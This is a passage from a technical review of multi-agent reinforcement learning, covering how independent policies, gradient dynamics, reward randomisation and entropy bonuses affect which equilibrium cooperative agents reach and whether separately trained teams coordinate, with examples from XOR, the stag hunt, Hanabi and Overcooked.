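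Some descriptions of these methods blur the distinction. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) gives each agent a separate diffusion policy with its own noise and claims that the combination captures complex joint distributions with several modes. It does so only if every combination of the agents' individual modes is acceptable. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (Li, Li et al., 2026) acknowledges that a joint flow captures how agents depend on each other but ties them together, while independent flows lose coordination. Its method also uses independent policies, so its convergence theorem targets the best policy of that form. Both methods outperformed earlier ones on ten standard tasks, which is evidence that flexible policies help teams get higher rewards, but not that a team covers several solutions.

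*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* trains one flow policy for the whole team, then replaces it with separate policies that run faster and use only local information. The method generates actions about 14.5 times as fast as diffusion methods. Each agent learns to reproduce its part of the joint policy's output from its own observation and part of the noise. The separate policies match the joint policy exactly only if the joint policy was a product policy. The paper proves that the mismatch is small when the imitation error is small, but the imitation error can't be small in the XOR game.

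Lee and colleagues show what goes wrong. An agent trained to minimise squared error learns the average of everything the joint policy might do, given what that agent can see. Suppose the joint policy plays (+1, −1) if agent 1's noise z₁ is larger than agent 2's noise z₂, and (−1, +1) otherwise. Agent 1 sees only z₁, so it can't tell which noise is larger. Its best guess is

(+1) · P(z₂ < z₁) + (−1) · P(z₂ > z₁) = 2Φ(z₁) − 1

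where Φ(z₁) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below z₁. Over many draws, this guess is spread evenly between −1 and +1. The joint policy had two sharp peaks, and imitation has turned them into a flat distribution.

Even separate policies that keep both peaks succeed only half the time. If the joint policy also gives the useless in-between action (0, 0) probability m, and each separate policy copies its agent's distribution under the joint policy, the success rate falls to (1 − m)²/2, or 32% for m = 0.2. Lee and colleagues therefore address the in-between actions and the mixing of solutions separately. They first assign each region of the noise to a single solution, which removes most of the in-between actions from the joint policy. In their XOR experiment, the separate policies still mixed the two solutions after this step. When all agents also received a shared signal,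 with the joint policy unchanged, their actions concentrated on the two valid combinations.

### Two assignments from one starting position

An experiment by Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TeamFlowRL*, seems at first to contradict this. They trained flow policies on recorded play, then improved them through practice with a team reward. In one task, Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks, A, B and C. They ran the trained team 64 times from the same starting position and, for comparison, ran a team with Gaussian policies trained on the same recordings.

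| Landmarks of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Flow policies | Gaussian policies |
|---|---|---|
| **C, A, B** | 35 | 0 |
| **A, C, B** | 28 | 0 |
| **B, C, A** | 0 | 63 |
| **Not all landmarks covered** | 1 | 1 |

The flow team used two solutions and failed only once. Agent 3 goes to B in both solutions, so they differ only in how agents 1 and 2 divide A and C, which is an XOR game. If those two agents had each picked a landmark independently, with the observed frequencies, and never changed course, they would have clashed in about half of the runs, causing about 32 failures. The agents must therefore have coordinated somehow.

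The agents had no shared signal. Zou and colleagues specify that each agent draws fresh noise at every step and uses only its own local information, so at each step the team follows a product policy. The agents also didn't choose in order or send each other their actions. They could still coordinate over time, because agents in the standard version of Spread can see their teammates' positions and a trip to a landmark takes many steps. Small random differences in the first few moves could bring one agent closer to A, after which the other would head for C. This is the same process as in the repeated XOR game, except that a hesitant first step does little harm.

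The paper doesn't explain how the agents settle on an assignment, so this explanation is an inference from how the policies work. Hiding the teammates' positions and counting the clashes would be an easy way to test it. The agents with Gaussian policies could also see their teammates, yet they always used the same assignment. Flexible policies may therefore have helped by keeping both first moves available, while the agents' reactions to each other prevented clashes.

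The two solutions come from one trained team and one starting position, and the paper doesn't compare their returns. Flow policies also don't always produce different solutions. Zou and colleagues ran two simulated robot arms passing a cube 31 times from the same starting position. The flow team's paths varied by about 1.6 cm, compared with 0.4 cm when every run used the same noise. The noise changed the movements, but the arms followed the same route every time.

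## Why does training settle on one solution, and how much depends on the starting point?

In the XOR game, gradient learning drives two agents away from randomising and towards one of the two solutions. Which one they reach depends on which agent starts out more inclined to play action 1. The equations are simple enough to solve exactly.

### Gradient learning in XOR

Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play action 1. The expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so it changes at rate 1 − 2q as p rises, and at rate 1 − 2p as q rises. Write p = ½ + x and q = ½ + y. If both agents follow these slopes in very small steps, then

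x′ = −2y and y′ = −2x

where the prime means the rate of change during training. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives

(x − y)′ = 2(x − y) and (x + y)′ = −2(x + y)

The difference between the agents grows exponentially and their sum shrinks towards zero. The agent that starts with the higher chance of playing action 1 therefore ends up always playing it, and the other ends up always playing action 2.

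| Starting p and q | Reward at the start | Outcome | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.51 and 0.50** | 0.50 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| **0.50 and 0.51** | 0.50 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| **0.90 and 0.80** | 0.26 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| **0.90 and 0.90** | 0.18 | Both toss coins | ½ |

In the third row, both agents begin by playing action 1 less often. Agent 2 changes faster because agent 1 is more likely to play action 1. When q reaches ½, p has only fallen to 0.76, and from then on p rises to 1 while q falls to 0.

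A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. In XOR, the line p = q divides the possible starting points into two equal basins. Starting close to the line adds little training time. If x + y = 0, an initial difference of 0.01 between p and q takes 2.3 units of time to grow into a full solution, and a difference of 0.0001 takes 4.6.

On the line, x and y are equal and both shrink to zero, so each agent ends up choosing between two actions with equal probability, for a return of ½. Even a slight disturbance moves agents with separate policies off the line, but agents that share one policy and receive the same input can't leave it, because every update changes both of them in the same way.

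Training also adds noise because it estimates the slope from a limited number of episodes. Suppose p = 0.50 and q = 0.49, and agent 1's policy has one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The true slope for θ is 0.005, but an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.035. The first update is mostly noise, and if the steps are large, it can move the team into the other basin. Two runs with different seeds can therefore reach different conventions even if they start from the same policies.

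### Why the coin-tossing equilibrium is unstable

Two agents that each choose an action by coin toss are in equilibrium, but the equilibrium is a saddle point because the reward falls if both shift towards the same action and rises if they shift towards different ones. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves a more general result for games in which all agents see the state. An equilibrium in which every agent plays every action with positive probability is never a local maximum of the team's return, unless every joint policy is equally good.

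*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends this to one-step equilibria in which agents randomise over only some of their actions, provided the return is not flat to second order across those actions. This condition excludes the all-optimal boxes described earlier, in which the reward gives neither agent a reason to stop randomising. Training settles on one box, which in XOR contains a single joint action.

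Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013; first presented in 2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, solved gradient learning for every game with two agents and two actions each. For each agent, they add its payoffs when the actions match and subtract its payoffs when they differ, which gives u for one agent and u′ for the other. If u and u′ have opposite signs, because one agent is rewarded for matching and the other for differing, their policies can cycle forever. Agents with a common reward have u = u′, so their policies never cycle. In XOR, both numbers are −2.

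According to one of the paper's lemmas, learning ends at the edge of the square of possible p and q whenever uu′ is positive. XOR agents that start with p = q are an exception, because they end at the square's centre. The centre is still an equilibrium, so the exception doesn't affect the main theorem, which is about average payoffs.

### Cross-play between separate runs

If the initialisation treats both agents alike, each XOR convention emerges in half of training runs, much as Claus and Boutilier found in a similar game. Every team gets a return of 1 in self-play, but two separately trained teams share a convention only half the time, so their cross-play return averages ½.

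The loss is larger with more agents. Suppose four-agent teams learn the permutation game, every run succeeds, and all 24 solutions are equally likely to emerge. A new team with members from different runs succeeds with these probabilities:

| Where the four agents come from | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| **All from one run** | 1 |
| **Three from one run, one from another** | 1/4 |
| **Two from each of two runs** | 1/6 |
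| **Four different runs** | 24/256 ≈ 0.09 |

The last figure is the same as for fully random play. Each agent always picks the same number, but when four agents come from separate runs, their numbers are as unrelated as four random draws. The same is true in XOR, where the average cross-play return of ½ equals that of two players who each choose by tossing a coin.

### When one equilibrium is better

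In XOR, the team earns the same reward whichever basin it starts in. The starting basin matters if the team earns 2 when both agents play action 1, 1 when both play action 2, and 0 when they differ. With p and q defined as before, the slopes are 3q − 1 and 3p − 1, and the boundary between the basins is the line p + q = 2/3. If the initial p and q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the team reaches the better equilibrium in 7 out of 9 runs and earns half as much in the other 2.

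More generally, let the two equilibria pay a and d, with a larger than d, and let a mismatch pay m, which is less than d. The boundary becomes

p + q = 2(d − m) / (a + d − 2m)

The right-hand side is always below 1, so the better equilibrium always has the larger basin. A severe penalty for mismatches only makes the two basins closer in size. So agents that start at random usually find the better equilibrium when they share a common reward and have two actions each. The trap in the penalty game described earlier depends on its third action.

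### The stag hunt

Agents with different rewards can fall into such a trap even in a game with only two actions. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets a very low payoff. The table gives both hunters' payoffs in one version of the game.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | −50, 3 |
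| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, −50 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria, and the hunters agree on the best outcome. The game isn't cooperative in the sense of a common reward, because the hunters receive different payoffs when one chooses stag and the other chooses hare.

A hunter gains from choosing stag more often only if its partner already chooses stag with probability above 51/52, or about 98%. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general threshold as 1/(1 + ε), where ε = (a − b)/(d − c). The payoffs are a for a shared stag, b for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, c for hunting stag alone, and d for both hunting hare. Here ε = 1/51.

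Their first theorem says that, if both hunters' initial chances of choosing stag are uniform between 0 and 1, policy gradient reaches the stag equilibrium with probability at most

1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

which is 3.8% for this table. The bound is the chance that at least one hunter starts above the threshold. That is necessary for success but not sufficient. Solving the equations as for XOR shows that the two initial probabilities must add up to more than 2/(1 + ε), or about 1.96. This happens with probability 2ε²/(1 + ε)², or one run in 1,352. When Tang and colleagues trained agents with a standard policy-gradient method on four versions of the table, with c between −5 and −100 and ten seeds each, the agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium.

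### Reward randomisation

More restarts are an expensive remedy if one run in 1,352 succeeds. Tang and colleagues instead change the rewards, which moves the boundaries of the basins. Their method, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient, has four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random.
2. Train a separate team on each.
3. Evaluate all the teams on the original rewards and keep the best.
4. If necessary, continue training that team on the original rewards.

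For the stag hunt, the payoffs a, b, c and d are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 for each run. The paper's second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, at least one of N such runs produces a pair that hunts stag, however severe the penalty in the original game.

The constant 0.6 is slightly too low. A random table is equally likely to make stag always better, hare always better, matching better, or differing better. With exact slopes and uniform starting points, both hunters end up choosing stag whenever stag is always better, half the time when matching is better, and never in the other two cases. Each run therefore succeeds with probability 3/8, and all N runs fail with probability 0.625ᴺ. The conclusion still holds, since at least one of ten runs succeeds with a probability of about 99%, compared with 0.7% for ten restarts on the original table.

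The researchers also tested a ten-round version of the table above, in which the hunters see each other's previous action. With ordinary training, the pair scored a total of 20, the payoff from hunting hare in every round. Agents trained on a table where only a shared stag had a nonzero payoff averaged 74.8 under the original payoffs, close to the maximum of 80.

For larger games, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few events and randomises the weights. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid gain 5 each for catching a monster together, but an agent loses 2 for meeting it alone and gains 2 for eating an apple. The method consistently found a cooperative strategy with a higher payoff than six alternatives. One alternative gave both agents the same reward, making the task a cooperative game, and another was the shared-signal method of Mahajan and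 colleagues.

The third test was a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround their prey together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. In the "aggressive" version, losing mass carries no penalty. The table shows average rewards over three seeds.

| Method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
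|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary policy gradient** | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| **Best of several ordinary runs** | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| **Best team from randomised rewards** | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| **The same team after further training** | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because it used as many parallel runs as the randomised method and varied only the seed. Trying more seeds accounted for most of the improvement in the standard version but didn't help in the aggressive version, where changing the rewards more than doubled the result.

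Tang and colleagues also tried to train a single network that took the reward weights as input. It behaved almost identically whatever the weights were, so the variety depended on training separate teams.

Changing the rewards can also affect which convention a team learns. If an XOR team earns 2 for (1, 2) and 1 for (2, 1) during training, it learns (1, 2) in 7 out of 9 runs. If only (1, 2) earns anything, it learns (1, 2) from almost every starting point. Either convention earns the full reward in the original game.

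### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems show that policy gradient converges in Markov potential games, which can have many states. In these games, when any one agent changes its policy alone, its return changes by exactly as much as Φ, a function of the joint policy that is the same for all agents. A cooperative game in which all agents see the state is a special case, with Φ equal to the team's return.

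*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents who follow their own slopes reach an approximate equilibrium from any starting policies. This means that no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, where ε is now any small positive number. The number of updates needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if the agents estimate the slopes from sampled episodes.

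That guarantee barely constrains the return. An XOR team with p = 0.51 and q = 0.50 satisfies it for ε = 0.01 before any training, because neither agent could gain more than 0.01 by changing only its own policy, yet the team earns only ½. The theorem guarantees that at least one policy during training is an approximate equilibrium, but this policy can be a saddle point that the team later leaves. Leonardos and colleagues also state that learning need not reach the maximum of Φ.

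*Gradient play in stochastic games* has a similar theorem and describes the equilibrium that learning reaches as uncertain, since it depends on the starting point and the shape of Φ nearby. A central controller is guaranteed to find the best joint policy, but its bound on the number of updates grows with the product of the agents' action counts, whereas the bound for gradient play grows with their sum.

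The same paper gives an example in which two agents repeatedly choose between two networks. They earn 2 when both are in the first, 1 when both are in the second, and nothing when they are apart. Moves sometimes fail, and each agent can base its choice on where both currently are. The game has 13 strict equilibria, meaning that any agent that deviates alone earns less. Runs from different random starting points ended in different equilibria with different returns, although the agents' possible gain from deviating fell to zero in every run.

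The paper also proves that every strict equilibrium has a basin around it, whose guaranteed size grows with the smallest loss from deviating. This fits the stag hunt, where a hunter loses 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium but 51 by deviating from the hare equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán similarly notes that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one where deviating loses more, rather than the one with the highest payoff.

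Both convergence theorems assume that each agent stores a separate probability for every action in every state. They don't cover neural networks.

### Steering learners into a better basin

An agent can also account for its partner's learning. Ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed during each update. The existing method Meta-MAPG adds two corrections, one for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates and one for how it affects its partner's. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) tests whether these corrections lead more runs to the cooperative equilibrium.

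The researchers trained stag hunters from a grid of 441 starting points. Ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of them, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. To find out which correction mattered, the researchers then ran every method from the same initial policies on each of 100 seeds. They repeated this test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating.

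| Method | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary policy gradient** | 27% | 8% |
| **Correction for own learning** | 27% | 8% |
| **Correction for partner's learning** | 42% | 32% |
| **Both corrections** | 42% | 37% |

The correction for the partner's learning accounts for essentially all of the effect. The 95% confidence intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly, but the grid provides stronger evidence. On the grid, Meta-MAPG succeeded from 72 more starting points, mostly near the boundary between the basins, and lost none. Larger steps don't explain the result, because ordinary policy gradient still succeeded from only 27.2% of starting points when its step size was scaled up to match.

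In theory, the correction shifts the point where learning stops, because it doesn't vanish at an equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose switching it off once the agents have entered the right basin. In a test with 80 seeds, this made no clear difference. The success rate was 42.5%, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on.

The benefit hasn't carried over to neural networks. The researchers ran 25 paired seeds on a version of Overcooked in which two cooks in separate parts of a kitchen must pass ingredients to each other. Correcting for the partner's learning gave the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary training, but a single run that scored 117 accounted for nearly all of that average. The median was zero for every method. On three other cooperative tasks, the methods performed about equally.

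Steering of this kind also can't make separately trained XOR teams compatible. It can favour a better equilibrium, but the two XOR conventions are equally good. The correction follows the same rule for both agents, so swapping their starting probabilities swaps the outcome, and half of the starting points still lead to each convention.

### Do seeds stand in for separate programs?

If the outcome depends so much on the starting point, changing the program might matter even more than changing the seed. In XOR, for example, suppose one program always starts agent 1 slightly more inclined to action 1, and another does the same for agent 2. With small enough noise, all seeds of the first program learn (1, 2), and all seeds of the second learn (2, 1). Cross-play is then perfect within each program but always fails between them.

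The comparison by Wolski and colleagues described earlier is a test for this problem. Its 11 working implementations came from a larger set of 22, for which the researchers trained 176 policies in total. The implementations differed in details such as the type and depth of the network, the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the discount on later rewards. The researchers discarded the other 11 because their average self-play scores were below 5. Confidence intervals for the two cross-play averages show how precise the comparison is:

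| Pairing | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Different seeds, same implementation** | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| **Different implementations** | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The intervals are consistent with a difference of about 0.3 in either direction. The result applies only to the half of the implementations that learned the game well. One research group also chose how the implementations varied, and independent programmers might interpret the same description less predictably.

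The study covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method, Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. Ordinary self-play lacks this protection, so an accidental bias in a program could matter more in self-play. Wolski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that one training setting, the weight of the entropy bonus, can change cross-play scores considerably.

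## Can an entropy bonus remove the dependence on the starting point?

In XOR, small initial differences between the agents grow until each agent always plays one action. An entropy bonus works against this by rewarding each agent for randomising. If the bonus is large enough, training reaches the same policy from every starting point. Depending on the game, that policy's return can be almost as high as without the bonus or no better than random play.

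### A threshold in the XOR game

Let p and q again be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play action 1. If the team earns a bonus of α times the entropy of each agent's choice, it maximises

F(p, q) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α [ h(p) + h(q) ]

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). At an optimum, the slope in p is zero, so

log( p / (1 − p) ) = (1 − 2q) / α

and the same equation holds with p and q swapped. Together they require q = 1 − p. Writing p = (1 + m)/2 turns both equations into

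m = tanh( m / 2α )

The right-hand side has slope 1/(2α) at m = 0 and flattens out on either side. If α is ½ or more, it equals m only at m = 0, where both agents choose between their two actions with equal probability. If α is below ½, it also equals m at one positive and one negative value, which are the two XOR conventions.

The learning equations give the same threshold. Near p = q = ½, the bonus changes the growth rate of the difference between the agents from 2 to 2 − 4α, so the difference grows if α is below ½ and shrinks if α is above it.

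The table assumes that each convention emerges in half of the runs. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between teams with opposite conventions. It is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if the teams never produce the same joint action and 0 if they behave identically.

| α | Chance that each agent plays action 1 | Self-play return | Average cross-play return | Entropy of one team | Divergence between opposite conventions |
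|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| **0.25** | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| **0.4** | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| **0.5 or more** | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 |

The bonus closes the gap between self-play and cross-play only by lowering the self-play return. It also makes each team more random and separate teams more alike. A collection of teams trained below the threshold contains both conventions, while teams trained above it all learn the same policy, which follows no convention.

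With the same α of 0.25, a central controller that follows the exponential distribution derived earlier plays both solutions and gets an average reward of 0.982, while independent agents settle on one solution and average 0.96. The threshold scales with the reward, so it would be 5 if the reward for success were 10 instead of 1.

### When the equilibria differ in value

The bonus is more useful if one equilibrium is better than the other. Take the earlier game in which the team earns 2 if both agents play action 1, 1 if both play action 2, and 0 otherwise. Without a bonus, 7 out of 9 runs reach the better equilibrium. The condition for an optimum is now

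log( p / (1 − p) ) = (3q − 1) / α

and its solutions have p = q. Above α ≈ 0.32, the solution near the poorer equilibrium disappears. At α = 0.33, every run ends with both agents playing action 1 about 99.8% of the time, for a return of about 1.99. The bonus removes the dependence on the starting point at almost no cost.

In game theory, the solutions of such equations are called quantal response equilibria, in which each player chooses better actions more often but not always. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that a tiny change in the amount of exploration can change how many of these equilibria exist and which are stable. Adjusting exploration can therefore move learners to a better or worse equilibrium, and the paper proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a 2023 result by Hussain, Belardinelli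 and Piliouras that, in one-step games with enough exploration, a standard model of learning reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point that gives every action a nonzero probability.

### The theorem for longer games

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for games with many steps and private observations. It concerns the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In XOR, for example, swapping the names of the two actions for both agents is a symmetry. A joint policy respects a symmetry, or is symmetry-equivariant, if the relabelling leaves it unchanged too.

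Always playing (1, 2) doesn't respect the XOR symmetry, because relabelling the actions turns it into (2, 1). Independent agents respect the symmetry only if each chooses its two actions with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of ½. No training method can therefore produce XOR agents that respect the symmetry and earn more than ½, unless the agents get more information.

The theorem assumes a tabular softmax policy, which stores a separate number θ(a | h) for every action a after every history h. An agent's action probabilities are

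π(a | h) = exp θ(a | h) / Σ_b exp θ(b | h)

It also assumes gradient flow, which means training with exact gradients and infinitely small updates. Under these assumptions, every Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps, states, actions and observations has a finite threshold α′. For any α above α′, training converges to the same joint policy from every starting point, and this policy respects every symmetry of the game. Agents from separate runs are therefore fully compatible.

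The proof first divides the learning equations by α, so that the reward has weight 1/α and the entropy has weight 1. Without the reward, the only resting point would be the uniform policy, and nearby policies would move towards it. A small weight on the reward shifts this resting point slightly without creating another one nearby. Policies that start far away also end up in this neighbourhood, because the entropy term pulls large positive or negative values of θ back towards zero.

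Because the resting point is unique, it is also symmetric. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the game gives a resting point, and since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

The theorem shows that the threshold is finite but doesn't give its size, and above it the policy may be close to random. The theorem also doesn't cover training with neural networks. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the result also held for ordinary training, with finite steps and noisy but unbiased slope estimates. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim in an erratum, but they still conjecture that it is true.

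### A game with a safe action

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game that has two incompatible optima and a safe alternative.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry of the game. Teams that settle on (1, 1) or (2, 2) earn 2, but players from teams with different conventions earn −2 when paired, so pairs drawn from a large, evenly split population earn 0 on average. If everyone plays action 3, every pair earns 1.

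The researchers trained five teams at each of six values of α from 0.4 to 1.4. The teams stopped breaking the symmetry somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2. Solving the equations in the same way as for XOR gives a threshold of about 1.10.

At α = 1.2, each agent plays action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the other two about 28%, so the team earns about 0.69. But if both agents then always take their most probable action, they play (3, 3) and earn 1.

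### Greedification

Forkel and colleagues call this last step greedification. It replaces a trained policy with one that always takes the most probable action, choosing evenly among any that tie. The greedified policy keeps every symmetry of the original. It often gets a higher return, because the agents no longer make the random mistakes that the bonus encouraged.

At a resting point of training, θ satisfies

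θ(a | h) = Q(a | h)/α + a constant that depends only on h

where Q(a | h) is the expected return of taking action a after history h if everyone then continues with the trained policies. The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest expected return. However, Q measures returns with partners who still act randomly. The best action with a random partner need not be the best with a greedified one, and this is why greedification can fail.

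A second small game from the paper shows such a failure. The team earns 3 if both agents play action 1 or both play action 2. It earns 2 if both play action 3, and nothing otherwise. Above the threshold, actions 1 and 2 are equally likely and action 3 is less likely. Each greedified agent therefore chooses at random between actions 1 and 2, and the team earns 1.5 on average. Always playing action 3 would earn 2 and also respects the symmetry.

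The ten-lever game has the same structure. With nearly random partners, each of the nine best levers looks slightly better than the lever worth 0.9. Greedified agents choose among the nine and match about 11% of the time, although they could have earned 0.9 every time by all pulling the tenth lever.

Greedification can also reintroduce arbitrary conventions. Above the XOR threshold, the exact policy gives both actions equal probability, but a real training run might end with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. Taking the most probable action turns this small, arbitrary difference into a fixed choice that may differ from run to run.

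### Why the kind of bonus matters

The theorem applies to a bonus that rewards each choice only for its own entropy. Many practical policy-gradient methods use such a bonus. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning counts the entropy of the whole episode, so it also rewards an action for leading to situations where the agents can randomise more. The two approaches are the same in one-step games.

In longer games, the entropy bonus can make the agents break a symmetry. Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the game with the safe action. If the first round earns 2, each agent then chooses among ten dummy actions that earn nothing. Random choices in this second round add log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of entropy, but the agents reach this round only if they match on action 1 or action 2.

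Under the maximum-entropy objective, such a match is worth 2 + 4.61α. Raising α increases the incentive to settle on one of the two conventions. However large α is, the objective has two incompatible maxima, one in which both agents mostly play action 1 and one in which both mostly play action 2. A bonus for each choice's own entropy doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't reward first-round choices for the entropy of the second round.

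### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a limited kind of hint. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in the right order. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if the players share a code, so separately trained teams can easily develop incompatible conventions.

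Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and then made the resulting policies greedy. They did four runs per setting, or five when there were five players. The agents in this table had networks with a memory of past observations.

| Players | α | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| **2** | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
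| **3** | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| **3** | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| **5** | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score by nine points, with almost no loss in self-play. The best earlier cross-play score was 24.30, from a method designed specifically for coordination with strangers. The improvement was larger in bigger groups, where agents trained with the small bonus scored close to zero with partners from other runs. With five players, a gap of about two points remained between self-play and cross-play. A different network design reduced the gap to 0.14, with scores of 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

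The researchers chose the two-player coefficient of 0.05 by searching over ten values, but they trained new teams for the table, so the result doesn't merely reflect a lucky choice. Teams trained with different coefficients also worked together almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and similar. Agents that remembered only their latest observation needed a much larger bonus to become compatible.

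The results with a small bonus are much less stable. Another set of four two-player runs, reported in an appendix, used α = 0.01 and the same type of network but averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The true benefit of the larger bonus may therefore be well below nine points.

The appendix also shows that another setting, λ, matters besides α. It controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates. When λ is 0, training relies on them heavily, and when λ is 1, it relies mainly on the returns the agents received. The table gives two-player cross-play scores.

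| λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 18.04 | 20.09 | 20.99 |
| **0.5** | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| **0.8** | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
| **0.9** | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| **0.95** | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
| **1** | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

With the entropy coefficient α at 0.05, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94, while self-play stayed above 24. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critic can favour one convention and lead the agents to break the symmetry. Raising λ to 1 at the same α gave a score of 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play, so the agents were compatible but played much worse. A developer who changes only α could easily miss the combination of α and λ that works.

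### Overcooked and Yokai

Forkel and colleagues also tested five kitchens in Overcooked. The earlier studies they knew of had used entropy coefficients (α) between 0.005 and 0.1. In some kitchens, the greedified teams' cross-play scores kept improving up to α = 0.50. Without greedification, both self-play and cross-play scores were much lower at such high values.

The method failed in Yokai, the game that Wolski and colleagues used to compare implementations. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn the game, and greedification did not make them play well.

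*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on three other tasks. In the first, two players must pick the same one of five cards without communicating. Ordinary agents matched every time in self-play but only at chance level in cross-play. No entropy coefficient up to 100,000 raised cross-play above chance.

The XOR calculation predicts this, because the five cards are interchangeable and the best symmetric policy matches only one time in five. The greedified teams still did better in self-play than in cross-play at every coefficient. A likely reason is that teammates share a network, so greedification turns the same accidental preference into the same choice for both, and that preference differs between runs.

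In the second task, two agents must collect apples that neither can pick up alone. The bonus raised both self-play and cross-play scores but didn't fully close the gap between them. In a version of Overcooked where only one cook sees the recipe, the cross-play score matched the self-play score only after the bonus had greatly reduced the latter.

Benintendi and colleagues' own method shows each agent where its partner is looking and trains both to attend to the same objects. In the card game, it scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play. The other agents did not see their partner's attention, so the comparison is not only between training methods. Without this information, the method did no better than chance. Agents can break the tie during play if they have something to react to, which an entropy bonus doesn't provide.

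### The price of a reliable signal

The symmetric policy can also be poor because it depends on actions that agents with a large entropy bonus don't perform reliably. Forkel and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob can guess which. Alice can switch a light on, switch it off, show Bob the animal for a reward of −3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob earns 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or declines to guess for a reward of 1. The team receives all the rewards.

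The best teams use the light as a code and earn 10, but "on" can mean either animal. When players from two teams with opposite codes are paired, they lose 10. The best policy that respects the symmetry is for Alice to show Bob the animal, which earns 10 − 3 = 7. At coefficients of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5, the greedified teams did this and were fully compatible.

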